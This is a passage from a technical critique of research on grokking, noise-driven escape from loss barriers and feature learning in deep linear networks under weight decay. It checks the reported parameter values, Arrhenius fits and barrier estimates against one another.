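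The text and the appendix give the weight decay in these runs as 0.32, but the figure caption gives 0.03. The value of 0.32 is consistent with preparing the traps at 0.361 and 0.43, but not with the claim that the state with both features has the lowest loss. At 0.32, the loss should be lower with the weaker feature unlearned, and noise should remove that feature more easily than restore it, since the barrier is only about 0.009 high from the learned side. In the experiments, the weaker feature disappeared at 0.36 instead of the calculated 0.351, but this difference is too small to resolve the inconsistency. The states with and without the feature have equal loss at 84% of the weight decay at which it disappears, regardless of the feature's strength. Even using the experimental value of 0.36, they have equal loss at 0.302, which is below 0.32. At 0.03, the claim would be true, but the barrier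 would be tiny.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested whether noise drives the escape by measuring escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each. If noise does drive it, the logarithm of the escape time should increase linearly with the barrier height divided by the noise strength (the Arrhenius law). They took the noise strength to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit.

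The fit is less decisive than it looks because smaller learning rates slow down any kind of training. If the time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, the same five points would still give an R² of about 0.91. The batch size was 64 throughout, and varying it at a fixed learning rate would separate the effect of noise from that of smaller steps.

The estimates of the barrier's height also differ. Ersoy and Wiesner calculate a minimum height of 0.003 at β = 0.32, with the top of the barrier at λ = 0.41. But the top always lies below η/4, which is 0.2 here, and their equation gives a corrected height of 0.028. The slope of the fitted line implies a height of 0.15 ± 0.05, about five times the corrected value.

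They attribute the gap between their two estimates to the many other directions in weight space. But in their formula this correction is proportional to the noise strength, so dividing by the noise strength makes it a constant, which shifts the line without changing its slope. An error in converting the learning rate into a noise strength would change the slope, and may be a better explanation.

Wang and Jacot give a more basic reason for doubt. They proved that in deep linear networks with weight decay, random sampling of examples can make a network lose features but not regain them. The proof covers filling in missing matrix entries, with weak enough weight decay and small enough learning rates, so it does not rule out the escapes that Ersoy and Wiesner observed. But the mechanism should apply more widely. In a three-layer network, let u = λ^(1/3) be each layer's contribution to a feature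 of strength λ. Near zero, the gradient from the data and its random variation both shrink as u², while weight decay shrinks only as u, so weight decay dominates. Wang and Jacot therefore warn against treating the noise from random batches as thermal noise.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) find some support for the comparison with heat. If the labels are noisy, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's task, the long-run distribution of a feature's strength is approximately the one that heat would produce. Corlouer and colleagues also conclude that batch noise does not fundamentally change how deep linear networks learn, which is by pausing near one saddle point after another. These pauses need no barrier, because a saddle point is a flat place with a way down.

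### From trapped networks to grokking

Ersoy and Wiesner saw long delays only when networks started in traps that they had prepared. Their networks that started from random weights, as is usual in grokking, learned both features almost at once. The trap could explain grokking only if ordinary training first led a network into it.

The network also cannot memorise. It has two inputs and two outputs, so four numbers determine everything it computes, too few to fit each of 512 noisy examples. In the main runs, training and test error therefore improved together.

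A further run, with only 25 training examples and a weight decay of 0.0025, did produce a gap. A trapped network's test error stayed much higher than its training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply. Ersoy and Wiesner see this as evidence that grokking does not require memorisation. But for a feature of strength 0.8, the barrier would be only about 10⁻⁸ high. They also give a batch size of 64, larger than the whole training set. If every step used all 25 examples, there was no batch noise to drive an escape, and slow growth from a very small starting value would explain the delay better.

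Even if noise does drive these escapes, the coexisting states belong to the network as a whole. A network that has learned one of two features has partly generalised, but the division is between the features, and its neurons have not split into two groups. A rotation can mix the neurons of a hidden layer, and the next layer can undo it, without changing the output or the weight penalty.

The three-layer calculation does have a close counterpart in modular addition. For small weights, each layer's contribution changes in proportion to

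ηu² − βu,

which has the same form as the equation that Wang, Yao and colleagues derived for one frequency in a squaring neuron. The threshold in their equation therefore marks the top of a loss barrier between carrying a wave and carrying none, even though the network has only one hidden layer. This barrier need not hold up the network as a whole, because neurons that start above the threshold can learn the rule without crossing anything.

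Entropy sampling could test for a mixture of neurons if it counted specialised neurons instead of correct test answers. Near the critical dataset size, with training noise and weight decay included, a stable mixture would give a single peak at an intermediate share of specialised neurons. Two peaks, one with hardly any neurons specialised and one with nearly all, would mean the network as a whole has two competing states.
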